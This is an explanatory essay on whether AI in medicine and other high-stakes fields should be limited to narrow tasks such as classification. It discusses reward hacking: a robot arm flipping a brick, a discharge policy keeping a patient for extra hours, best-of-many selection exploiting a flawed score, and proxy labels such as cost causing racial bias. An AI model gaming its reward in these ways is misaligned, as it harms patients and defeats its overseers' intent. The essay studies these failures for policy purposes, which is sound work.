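# Requiring narrow AI tasks instead of open-ended optimization in medicine, finance, infrastructure and defense

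## What would a narrow-task mandate require, and what would it rule out?

A narrow-task mandate is a binding rule that limits artificial intelligence, in a given use, to bounded jobs such as classifying or ranking cases. In its strict form, it also bars systems that learn by trial and error to maximize a reward. Few laws impose such a rule outright, but parts of it exist in medicine, aviation and defense, and some researchers and regulators want more of it wherever mistakes can kill people or lose large sums of money. They worry mainly that a system with an open-ended objective has many ways to score well while doing something nobody wanted. The main objection is that some of the hardest problems in these fields, such as adjusting a patient's medication over many months, require the kind of planning the rule would forbid.

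### Three models in one hospital

A hospital might run three models. One labels chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. Another ranks newly referred patients for a clinic's waiting list. The third recommends doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug during surgery.

The X-ray model comes from supervised learning, which means fitting a model to reproduce the correct answers attached to a set of examples. Radiologists label a large set of images, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match theirs as closely as possible. With images $x_i$, labels $y_i$ and a penalty $\ell$ for each wrong answer, training looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average penalty:

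$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The model's job is classification, which is assigning an input to one of a fixed list of categories.

The waiting list is a case of ranking, which means ordering a given set of items by a score, often one produced by a classifier. In *Improving musculoskeletal care with AI enhanced triage*, researchers trained a classifier to identify, from referral letters alone, patients who probably had rheumatoid arthritis, then sorted the letters by its score. Of the first 61 patients in the sorted list, 28 (45.9%) had arthritis, compared with 8 (13.1%) of the first 61 in the clinic's actual appointment order.

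The dosing model works differently. It comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system to choose actions that maximize a reward accumulated over time. The reward is a number the system receives after each step, and nobody supplies a correct answer for any step. What training produces is a policy, the rule by which the system picks an action in each situation. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected total:

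$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

In *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, for example, a policy chooses among 25 actions, which combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The policy receives +15 if the patient has no acute kidney injury within three days of surgery and −15 otherwise, so an injury that first appears on the fourth day carries no penalty. It also loses 1.75 whenever mean arterial pressure falls below 65 mm Hg or more than 20% below the patient's baseline. Ignoring the factor that shrinks later rewards, preventing one kidney injury (a swing of 30 points) counts as much as avoiding about seventeen steps of low blood pressure.

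Trial and error on surgical patients is hard to get approved, so medical researchers often use offline RL, which learns from recorded decisions with no new trials during training. The objective is still the same as it would be in trial-and-error training.

### How a score comes apart from its purpose

Each of the three models works toward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. The X-ray model matches radiologists' labels, which are a good but imperfect guide to disease. The dosing policy is rewarded for kidney function and blood pressure, which are parts of a good recovery. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). In their example, a designer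 wants a robot to move a mug promptly without breaking anything. The design specification might be a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalizes slowness or a wrong final position. Any gap between what the designer wants and what the formula rewards can show up in the robot's behavior.

Specification gaming is scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. When the objective is a reward, researchers also call it reward hacking. The classic example involves a Lego-stacking robot.

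Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, since random movement almost never produces one. So the researchers added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. The arm received 0.125 for bringing its fingers close to the brick, 0.25 once the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1.0 for the stack. They explained the 0.25 reward by noting that such a height "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

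That assumption failed. One version of the reward measured the brick's height from the wrong reference point, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies as the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raised that face high enough to trigger the grasping reward, so the arm learned to flip the brick without grasping it. Krakovna explained in the comments under *Specification gaming* that the reward was a fixed amount past the 3 cm mark, and flipping the brick was the easiest way to get it. Many retellings instead have the reward growing with height, but then an upside-down brick on top of the other one would have earned even more. In another version, Popov and colleagues found that the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward arrived.

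Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behavior to the misspecified task, not to a flaw in the RL algorithm. That diagnosis alone counts against a ban on RL, since the remedy would be a better reward. But they also point out that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm can find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss. The same small mistake in a reward therefore becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve, and supporters of a mandate give more weight to this second point.

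### Four things a rule could restrict

"Keep AI to narrow tasks" sounds like one demand. It could be any of four.

A rule could restrict how a model is trained, for instance by allowing supervised learning and forbidding reinforcement learning. Two models could then give identical advice on every patient, but only one would be legal because they were trained differently.

A rule could instead restrict the form of the output to a label or an ordering. Under this rule, the dosing policy above would count as a classifier, because it picks one of 25 fixed combinations. To exclude it, the rule would have to distinguish categories that describe the patient from categories that specify how to treat the patient.

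The third target is decision authority, or what happens to an output, particularly whether a person weighs it or it takes effect automatically. The US FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, an educational resource with no legal force, places assistive and autonomous AI on a spectrum. Its two examples could use much the same classifier: an assistive product that shows a radiologist where an abnormality might be, and an autonomous one that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports with no radiologist involved.

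A person's nominal presence means little, and legislators have begun to define what the person must do. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted draft legislation on clinical AI on November 24, 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft requires "meaningful review" before a system counts as assistive. A licensed provider must evaluate each output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Review does not qualify if the clinician checks only a sample of outputs, if outputs go ahead unless the clinician stops them, or if the clinician has too many outputs to review in too little time.

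Last, a rule could settle whether the model may keep learning in use. A frozen model, which the FDA glossary calls "locked", always gives the same output for the same input, while a continually learning model changes with use. This is a separate question from whether the model was trained with RL. A developer can train a policy on a reward and freeze it before the first patient arrives, and a hospital can retrain an ordinary supervised classifier every night. People easily confuse the two, and the glossary's example of RL adds to the confusion because it describes a treatment planner that keeps adjusting as each patient responds.

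The four targets are independent, so a system can be narrow on one and open-ended on another. *e-Health Strategy for Surgical Prioritization* describes a surgical waiting list ordered using RL and digital twins, which simulate how each patient's condition changes. The scheduler sees a ranked list of names, as with the arthritis letters, but the training behind it is open-ended. The table covers five hospital systems, each of which is frozen and leaves the decision to a person unless its description states otherwise.

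| System | Rule: supervised training only | Rule: labels and orderings only | Rule: a person decides | Rule: frozen in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier that marks a spot for the radiologist | permits | permits | permits | permits |
| X-ray classifier that clears normal scans by itself | permits | permits | bars | permits |
| Waiting list with scores learned by RL | bars | permits | permits | permits |
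| RL dosing policy that advises the anesthetist | bars | depends on whether a dose counts as a label | permits | permits |
| Referral-letter classifier that retrains every night | permits | permits | permits | bars |

A hospital under all four rules would keep only the first system. Whether giving up the others is sensible depends on which harm the rule is meant to prevent. Limits on training target the cause of reward hacking, and limits on output reduce the effects a gamed score can have. A rule on decision authority doesn't prevent gaming, but it gives someone a chance to catch it. Freezing the model mostly keeps its pre-deployment test results relevant.

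### Who wants the restriction, and who does not

Rudner and Toner make the general case for narrow tasks. They argue that in simple, circumscribed applications, people will often notice a bad specification quickly, and the damage is likely to be limited when they don't. Until researchers get much better at conveying complex objectives, they write, machine learning "will only be suited to narrow, tightly prescribed settings". That was in December 2021, when most deployed systems did things like recommend products or detect card fraud. Developers now seem to have deployed AI beyond such settings without first meeting that condition. Some proposals go further than Rudner and Toner. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), for example, would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Others, such as *Position* (2025), propose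 instead to regulate AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which is closer to regulating their decision authority than their training.

In medicine the loudest calls for restriction also concern authority. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a pilot that Utah launched in January 2026, in which a system from the company Doctronic issues routine prescription renewals for patients with chronic conditions. On April 20 the state's Medical Licensing Board called for suspending such systems pending further review of their legality and safety. The consumer group Public Citizen backed the board in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026). Renewing routine prescriptions is about as narrow as clinical work gets, so narrowness alone did not reassure the board or Public Citizen.

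Opponents would rather judge a system by its results. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model state bill that would license companies to deliver care through AI, up to fully autonomous diagnosis and prescribing. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a company would get a provisional license for two years and a full one once its system performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state took longer than 90 days to decide, the company would automatically get the provisional license based on its own sworn statement. The bill also targets rules that materially restrict an AI provider's scope of practice, which would presumably include a narrow-task mandate. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which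 circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted a similar draft submitted by a member, the *Clinical AI Services Act*.

Researchers who work on dosing have a more technical objection. A longer gap between infusions today can leave too little drug in the blood later, and a larger dose today can cause toxicity later. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* argues that RL suits chronic disease because it scores today's decision by such delayed effects. A model that only reproduces past doses can anticipate these effects only as well as the prescribing doctors did. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a critical review, takes a middle position, treating RL as promising decision support but rejecting it as a replacement for clinical judgment. Its prerequisites for use include good long-term data, careful handling of confounding (other factors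 that distort the apparent effect of a treatment) and prospective validation. In the terms above, this position restricts the system's authority but not how it is trained.

### What existing rules do instead

Existing rules mostly approximate a narrow-task mandate through scope limits, exemptions and approvals. Aviation guidance long covered supervised learning but not reinforcement learning, and the EU AI Act exempts certain narrow tasks. Neither is a general ban on optimizing for a reward.

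Approval requirements are the most common way of limiting AI in American medicine. Under the Utah draft, a system that acts before a clinician reviews its output could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract between the company, the AI office and the agency that regulates the activity. The contract requires regular audits and can give the company time to fix a violation before it is penalized. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft classifies systems by what they do before a clinician decides. A reinforcement learning dosing policy that waits for the anesthetist's decision would apparently be in the same assistive class as software that drafts notes.

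Federal regulators handle learning in use in a similar way. Under the FDA's final guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer describes in advance how it will modify an AI device and test each change (summarized by the law firm King & Spalding, 2024). Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In defense, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual authorization bill in June 2026 to keep humans in authority over lethal force, which again restricts who decides without restricting training (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

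In Washington, by contrast, Senator Bill Cassidy's discussion draft, open for comment until December 1, 2026, proposes a Medicare trial of payments for autonomous clinical AI, as Nonalgorithmic reports. Utah's draft would allow such systems only under temporary agreements.

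## Why might a narrower task leave less room for gaming?

In theory, a narrow task may leave less room for gaming because the model's output cannot change the answer it is scored against. When a classifier trains on an X-ray, a radiologist has already labeled the image, and the classifier's output does not alter that label. A dosing policy's output, by contrast, affects the patient, whose later condition determines the policy's later rewards.

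### The two objectives compared

Supervised learning minimizes the average penalty $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$ over a fixed set of examples. Changing the model $f$ changes its answers, but not the inputs $x_i$, the labels $y_i$ or the weight $1/n$ on each example.

The expected total that RL maximizes also depends on the states the patient passes through:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim T(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

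The state $s_t$ describes the patient at step $t$. The reward function $R$ scores the action $a_t$ in that state, and the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. So the policy affects the total reward by determining the action and, through $T$, by influencing every state that follows.

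A second way of writing the RL objective makes the contrast sharper. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the form

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is its visit count, the expected number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. In supervised learning the dataset fixes the weights. In RL the policy sets them, so it can raise its total by acting better in each state or by spending more time in states where the reward happens to be generous. The second route is the one that worries supporters of a mandate.

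*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows the same distinction in its diagrams. The supervised learning diagram has no arrow from the answer to the label, while the RL diagram has arrows from each action to the next state, and from there to the next reward.

A fixed dataset doesn't remove those arrows. Offline RL also trains on records that nothing can change, but it values each action by the states that will probably follow, so an action still scores higher if it steers patients toward high-reward states. The policy can also exploit errors in those predictions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that over large sets of policies, any model of the environment that ranks some policies differently from reality will also put some pair in the opposite order, unless it scores every policy the same. Freezing the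 policy doesn't help either because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, a frozen policy still acts as if it were optimizing its training reward.

Practitioners' anecdotes offer weak support for the same conclusion. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behavior and describes models trained with RL as "exceptionally prone" to hacking their objectives. Because the anecdotes were selected for being surprising, they can't show how often either kind of training goes wrong.

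### A patient who could go home at hour 10

Suppose a hospital trains a policy to decide, each hour, whether a patient stays or goes home. The designer rewards the policy with 1 point for each hour the patient is stable and 20 points at discharge. One patient is stable throughout, could leave at hour 10, and must leave by hour 72.

Prompt discharge scores 10 + 20 = 30, and waiting for the deadline scores 72 + 20 = 92. The designer meant the hourly point to indicate recovery, but it also rewards keeping a bed occupied. A larger discharge bonus wouldn't fix this, because both options earn it and waiting would still score 62 points more.

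Discounting changes the answer. If the patient leaves at hour $T$ and $\gamma$ is below 1, the total is

$$V(T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t+20\,\gamma^T=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^T\Big(20-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

The term $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the value of staying forever. At a discount factor of 0.95 it equals 20, the same as the bonus, so the bracket is zero and every departure time scores 20.

| Discount factor per hour | Leave at hour 10 | Leave at hour 72 |
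|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 30 | 92 |
| 0.99 | 27.6 | 61.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 13.5 | 10.0 |

Whether the patient goes home on time therefore depends on a setting with no obvious clinical meaning. The example is invented, but Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, report similar loitering in reinforcement learning for intensive care.

A classifier could replace the policy and answer one question each hour: is this patient ready for discharge? Clinicians would first go through old charts and mark every hour yes or no. If the label is yes from hour 10 onward, a model that keeps answering no makes 62 errors before hour 72 and gets no reward for the longer stay.

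A bad label brings the problem back. Clinicians' time is expensive, so the hospital might take its labels from the discharge records instead, marking yes only at the hour when the patient actually left. Suppose the ward used to keep such patients until hour 72 because insurers paid by the day. The labels for hours 10 to 71 now read no, and a classifier with a perfect score recommends the same 62-hour delay. The difference is that this classifier copies a delay the ward already practiced, while a policy learning by trial and error could discover the delay on a ward that had always sent people home on time. (Shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an incidental feature that tracks the label, is a separate way for classifiers to fail.)

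Labels taken from records also stop being independent of the classifier once staff act on its output. If nurses keep every patient the classifier marks as not ready, next year's records will match its predictions. This is performative prediction, in which people act on a prediction and thereby change the outcome. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a trusted system that bankrupts a company by forecasting that its shares will be worthless. One remedy they discuss is to score a system only on what would happen if nobody read its answer. On the ward, that would mean retraining the classifier only on patients whose staff never saw its output.

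### Would a better reward be enough?

Skalse and colleagues asked how good a proxy has to be before optimizing it is safe, and their answer is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix the 92-point stay by writing a better reward.

They define a proxy as hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)<J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

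In words, moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ improves the proxy score but makes the real outcome worse. A proxy is unhackable if no such pair of policies exists. Two kinds of proxy are trivially unhackable and of little interest. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same score, and an equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never scores a worse set of rooms above a better one. But a proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Leaving something out of a reward can therefore be harmless or harmful, and the designer can't tell which without knowing the true values.

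That robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but a stochastic policy can choose by chance, for example by discharging a patient with probability 0.3. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward. The result still holds when the set is limited to policies that come close to the best proxy score, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

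A one-time choice among three treatments shows how allowing random choices can make a proxy hackable. Suppose treatments A, B and C have true values of 10, 5 and 0, and the proxy scores them 10, 0 and 0. If the only options are the three fixed choices, the proxy is unhackable because it gives B and C the same score but never ranks a worse treatment above a better one. Now allow a policy that gives A to 10% of patients, chosen at random, and C to the rest. On average, it scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. Always giving B scores 0 on the proxy but has a true value of 5, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher.

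Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the set of policies is finite, any true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of just two policies always do, so any non-trivial proxy either ranks the pair correctly or is hackable. Those in the discharge example also lie on one line, despite its 63 possible departure times, so a reward that depends only on stable hours and discharge must favor the earliest departure, favor the latest, or score them all the same.

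The finite result doesn't prove that restricting a system's options makes it safe. It guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, and the hospital's proxy may not be one. A finite set of policies can also be enormous. If a policy picks one of 25 doses in each of 100 patient states, there are about $10^{140}$ possible deterministic policies. The result becomes practical when the list is short. If a hospital allows a choice among three approved protocols, a committee could compare the three pairs directly, though the hospital would then have little need for RL.

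The impossibility result isn't limited to RL either. It makes no assumption about how actions affect later states, so it also covers classifiers, whose outputs have no effect on them. Supervised learning removes the incentive to steer future states, but the model can still be trained on an imperfect proxy. For example, a model that misses ten cancers has higher label accuracy than one that raises fifteen false alarms, but most patients would prefer the second.

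Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for one small job, such as keeping blood pressure in range, is not safer than a reward meant to capture everything a patient cares about. If the narrow reward stands in for those broader values, the two will "invariably be hackable". They recommend limiting the available policies, limiting the optimization, or using methods that don't optimize a reward, such as imitation learning, which trains a system to copy demonstrations. A narrow-task mandate does some of this, depending on which restrictions it imposes.

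Under the theorem's strict definition, a proxy reward is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of even one pair of policies, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find the reversal. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and specify how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem gives regulators good reason to distrust assurances that a reward is safe to optimize without limit, but it can't be used to estimate how often a given dosing policy will harm someone.

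### Fewer actions, a shorter horizon or weaker search

If narrow systems turn out to game their objectives less, at least three explanations are possible, and each would justify a different rule.

One possible reason is that a narrower task makes fewer actions available. The discharge example gives this little support, since its policy has only two actions, stay and go, just as the classifier has only two labels. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a single button that cuts power to a million houses, where the only choice is whether to press it but the effect is huge. Removing the particular options that make gaming worthwhile does help. If the ward moved its deadline from hour 72 to hour 12, the undiscounted gain from delay would drop from 62 points to 2.

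A shorter horizon is the explanation that best fits the example. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter to the total. It is 20 hours at a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, and with a shorter horizon the policy sends the patient home. The classifier is an extreme case because each answer is scored immediately and has no later consequences to count. Short horizons also limit the damage from a faulty model of the patient. With rewards between 0 and 1, the simplified bound in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* allows reversals of up to about $100\delta$ at a discount factor of 0.9 and $10{,}000\delta$ at 0.99, where $\delta$ measures the largest error in the predicted next state.

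Dosing researchers object to the mandate because short horizons have drawbacks. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) links policies aimed only at immediate pain relief to higher mortality up to 30 days after discharge.

Short horizons are also harder to enforce than the formula suggests. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a game in which "defecting" always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A learner with a discount factor of zero should ignore the next round and defect. Yet in three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard RL method that estimates the value of each action, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. This happened because a learner that usually repeats its last action cooperates mostly in rounds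 just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher, so it overestimates what cooperating earns.

Their supervised test is more relevant to a mandate. A model had to predict two random numbers whose best guess was zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. With ordinary training, the model kept to the best guess. The researchers then trained many models side by side, regularly replacing the worst performers with copies of the best, and the models often learned to sacrifice accuracy now for easier predictions later. A hospital that compares several discharge classifiers each year and keeps the one whose ward had the best figures is doing the same thing more slowly. Each classifier would comply with a rule that allows only supervised learning, but selecting among them this way rewards long-run effects.

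The remaining explanation is weaker search: a system that tries fewer possibilities is less likely to stumble on the bad one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that shows the effect. A system can produce three outputs:

| Output | How often it appears | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
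| Rare and bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy works on ordinary outputs, since the good one scores higher than the mediocre one. Suppose someone draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The expected true quality is 0.74 with one draw and rises to 0.84 with the best of four. It falls to 0.47 with the best of a hundred, because a sample that large almost certainly includes the rare bad output, which gets the highest proxy score.

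That procedure doesn't involve RL. It ranks items and takes the top one, which a narrow-task mandate would permit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among outputs. Ranking ten million candidate trades creates far more chances for an item to score well because of a flaw in the score than ranking a waiting list of 60 names does, so a rule meant to limit search should probably limit the number of candidates as well as the type of training.

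In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) describe supervised learning and reinforcement learning with one general formula and argue for limiting optimization in both, by stopping training early or using smaller models. Their concern is general-purpose AI, and the title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. They concede that nobody can tell in advance when more optimization will start to do harm, which makes a legal limit hard to set.

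The evidence on stronger systems is mixed. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine combinations of environment and faulty reward, mainly by varying model size, and in four of them found a threshold where the proxy reward rose sharply as the true reward collapsed. *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents, found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though no model closed the gap. A plausible explanation is that more capable models are better at working out what a task is for, but optimizing harder for a fixed proxy still makes results worse. If so, requiring weaker models could increase gaming.

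Only one of the three explanations, the horizon, separates supervised learning from RL in principle. Designers can remove dangerous options and limit search with either kind of training. They can also shorten an RL system's horizon, for instance through limited-horizon training, so even the horizon explanation supports a ban on RL only if such limits prove unreliable.

### Someone still acts on the output

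Critics of the mandate can accept all of this and still object that narrowing a model only shifts the open-ended objective to whoever acts on the output.

AI developers already build systems this way when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a chatbot, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will like. That step is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset. The developers then train the chatbot to maximize the predicted score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that fitting the existing labels well isn't enough, because the reward model must also be reliable on the unusual answers that optimization produces. The whole system would look narrow to an inspector who examined only the reward model.

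People can do the same without RL. Suppose a ward manager earns a bonus for occupied beds, and the hospital lets patients stay only while the discharge classifier outputs "no". Staff will soon learn that ordering one more test, or charting a slightly high temperature, keeps the output at "no". The 72-hour stay then returns, even though the classifier is as accurate as ever on the old charts.

The best reply is that a hospital, a licensing board or a court can hold the manager to account. The manager could lose their job and can be made to explain a suspicious run of late temperatures. People also search for loopholes slowly, and most have scruples that aren't written into any bonus formula. Amodei and colleagues make the related point that systems that only make recommendations have relatively limited potential for harm, while systems with direct control can cause harm that people cannot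 necessarily correct.

I would trust that reply more for deliberate gaming than for honest mistakes.

 

Krueger and colleagues describe a model that predicted pneumonia was less risky for patients with asthma. The prediction matched the records because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and more of them did well. A doctor who relied on the score and treated an asthmatic patient less aggressively would have caused harm while following the data in good faith. Holding that doctor accountable would do little for the next patient unless someone was also accountable for how the hospital chose its labels.

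## How do classifiers and rankers fail their specifications?

Bounded tasks are open to specification gaming if the term covers every model that scores well while defeating the purpose of its task. A classifier can match its labels for the wrong reason, or match labels that measure the wrong thing, even though it can't steer patients toward a reward. Its predictions can also change the outcomes that people later use to judge it. People who act on the top item in a long ranking tend to pick one whose score is too high. All of these failures happen without RL. A language model trained with RL adds a further problem, because it can carry habits from that training into a task as small as choosing between two words.

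### An X-ray model that recognized the hospital

Shortcut learning arises because training penalizes only wrong answers. Any feature that helps predict the label lowers the penalty, whether or not it is related to the disease.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for this in 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in the NIH and Mount Sinai images and kept the Indiana images for testing. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A model that could identify an image's source could therefore use it as a strong predictor of the label.

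Their main measure was the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. To measure how well the clue alone predicted pneumonia, the researchers ignored the pictures and scored each image by its hospital's pneumonia rate, which gave an AUC of 0.861.

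That figure follows from how the images were split between the hospitals. In the combined data, about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. If one image of each kind is picked at random, 73% of the time the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and the hospital score ranks them correctly. Another 25% of the time both images come from the same hospital, and the score is right only half the time. Adding the 73% to half of the 25% gives about 0.86.

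The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images. On images from a single hospital, where telling the two hospitals apart doesn't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. With the threshold set for screening, to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the combined test and 77% in Indiana.

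Mount Sinai's patients were also older and mostly too ill to travel to the radiology department, and its labeling software counted a case as pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. So Zech and colleagues built five training groups of 20,000 patients each, with half from each hospital and a 5% pneumonia rate, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

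| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the disease, the better the model performed on data from the hospitals it was trained on, but none of that improvement carried over to the Indiana data. The Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the exact size of the decline there is uncertain.

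A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

Training a separate model for each hospital would not solve this problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient scans from emergency-department scans every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1%) than among the emergency patients (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only after looking through the images themselves.

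External testing catches many such shortcuts, but not all. Zech and colleagues mention that models for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, may learn to spot the chest tube that treats it. Chest tubes look much the same everywhere, so such a model could do well at every hospital and still miss newly arrived patients who don't have a tube yet.

### A care program that ranked patients by cost

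*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that a widely used care-management score predicted its label well, but that the label was the wrong thing to predict. Testing the model at another hospital would not have exposed this fault.

American health systems use such scores to choose patients for programs that provide dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The industry estimates that tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year. The programs are meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but no database contains a direct measure of need, so the developer trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year, which insurers record to the dollar.

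Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Scores above the 97th percentile put patients into the program automatically, and scores above the 55th prompted their doctors to consider it. The score predicted cost about equally well for the two groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But the score understated Black patients' need for care relative to White patients'. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

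The gap arose because annual spending on Black patients was $1,801 lower than on White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and childcare, and to how doctors and patients interact. The model never received patients' race, but predicting spending accurately was enough to produce the gap because spending already reflected unequal care.

The study's best-known result comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatic enrollments from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the gap more than it predicts what a better model could achieve, because the swaps used health data from the year the score was meant to predict. In a second experiment, which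 is more informative about remedies, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same data, but with a different label for each.

| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs among the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions among the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
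| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The table shows hackability, as Skalse and colleagues define it, in an ordinary supervised ranker. Moving from the bottom row to the top row improves the result on the proxy, which is cost, but worsens the result on what cost stands for.

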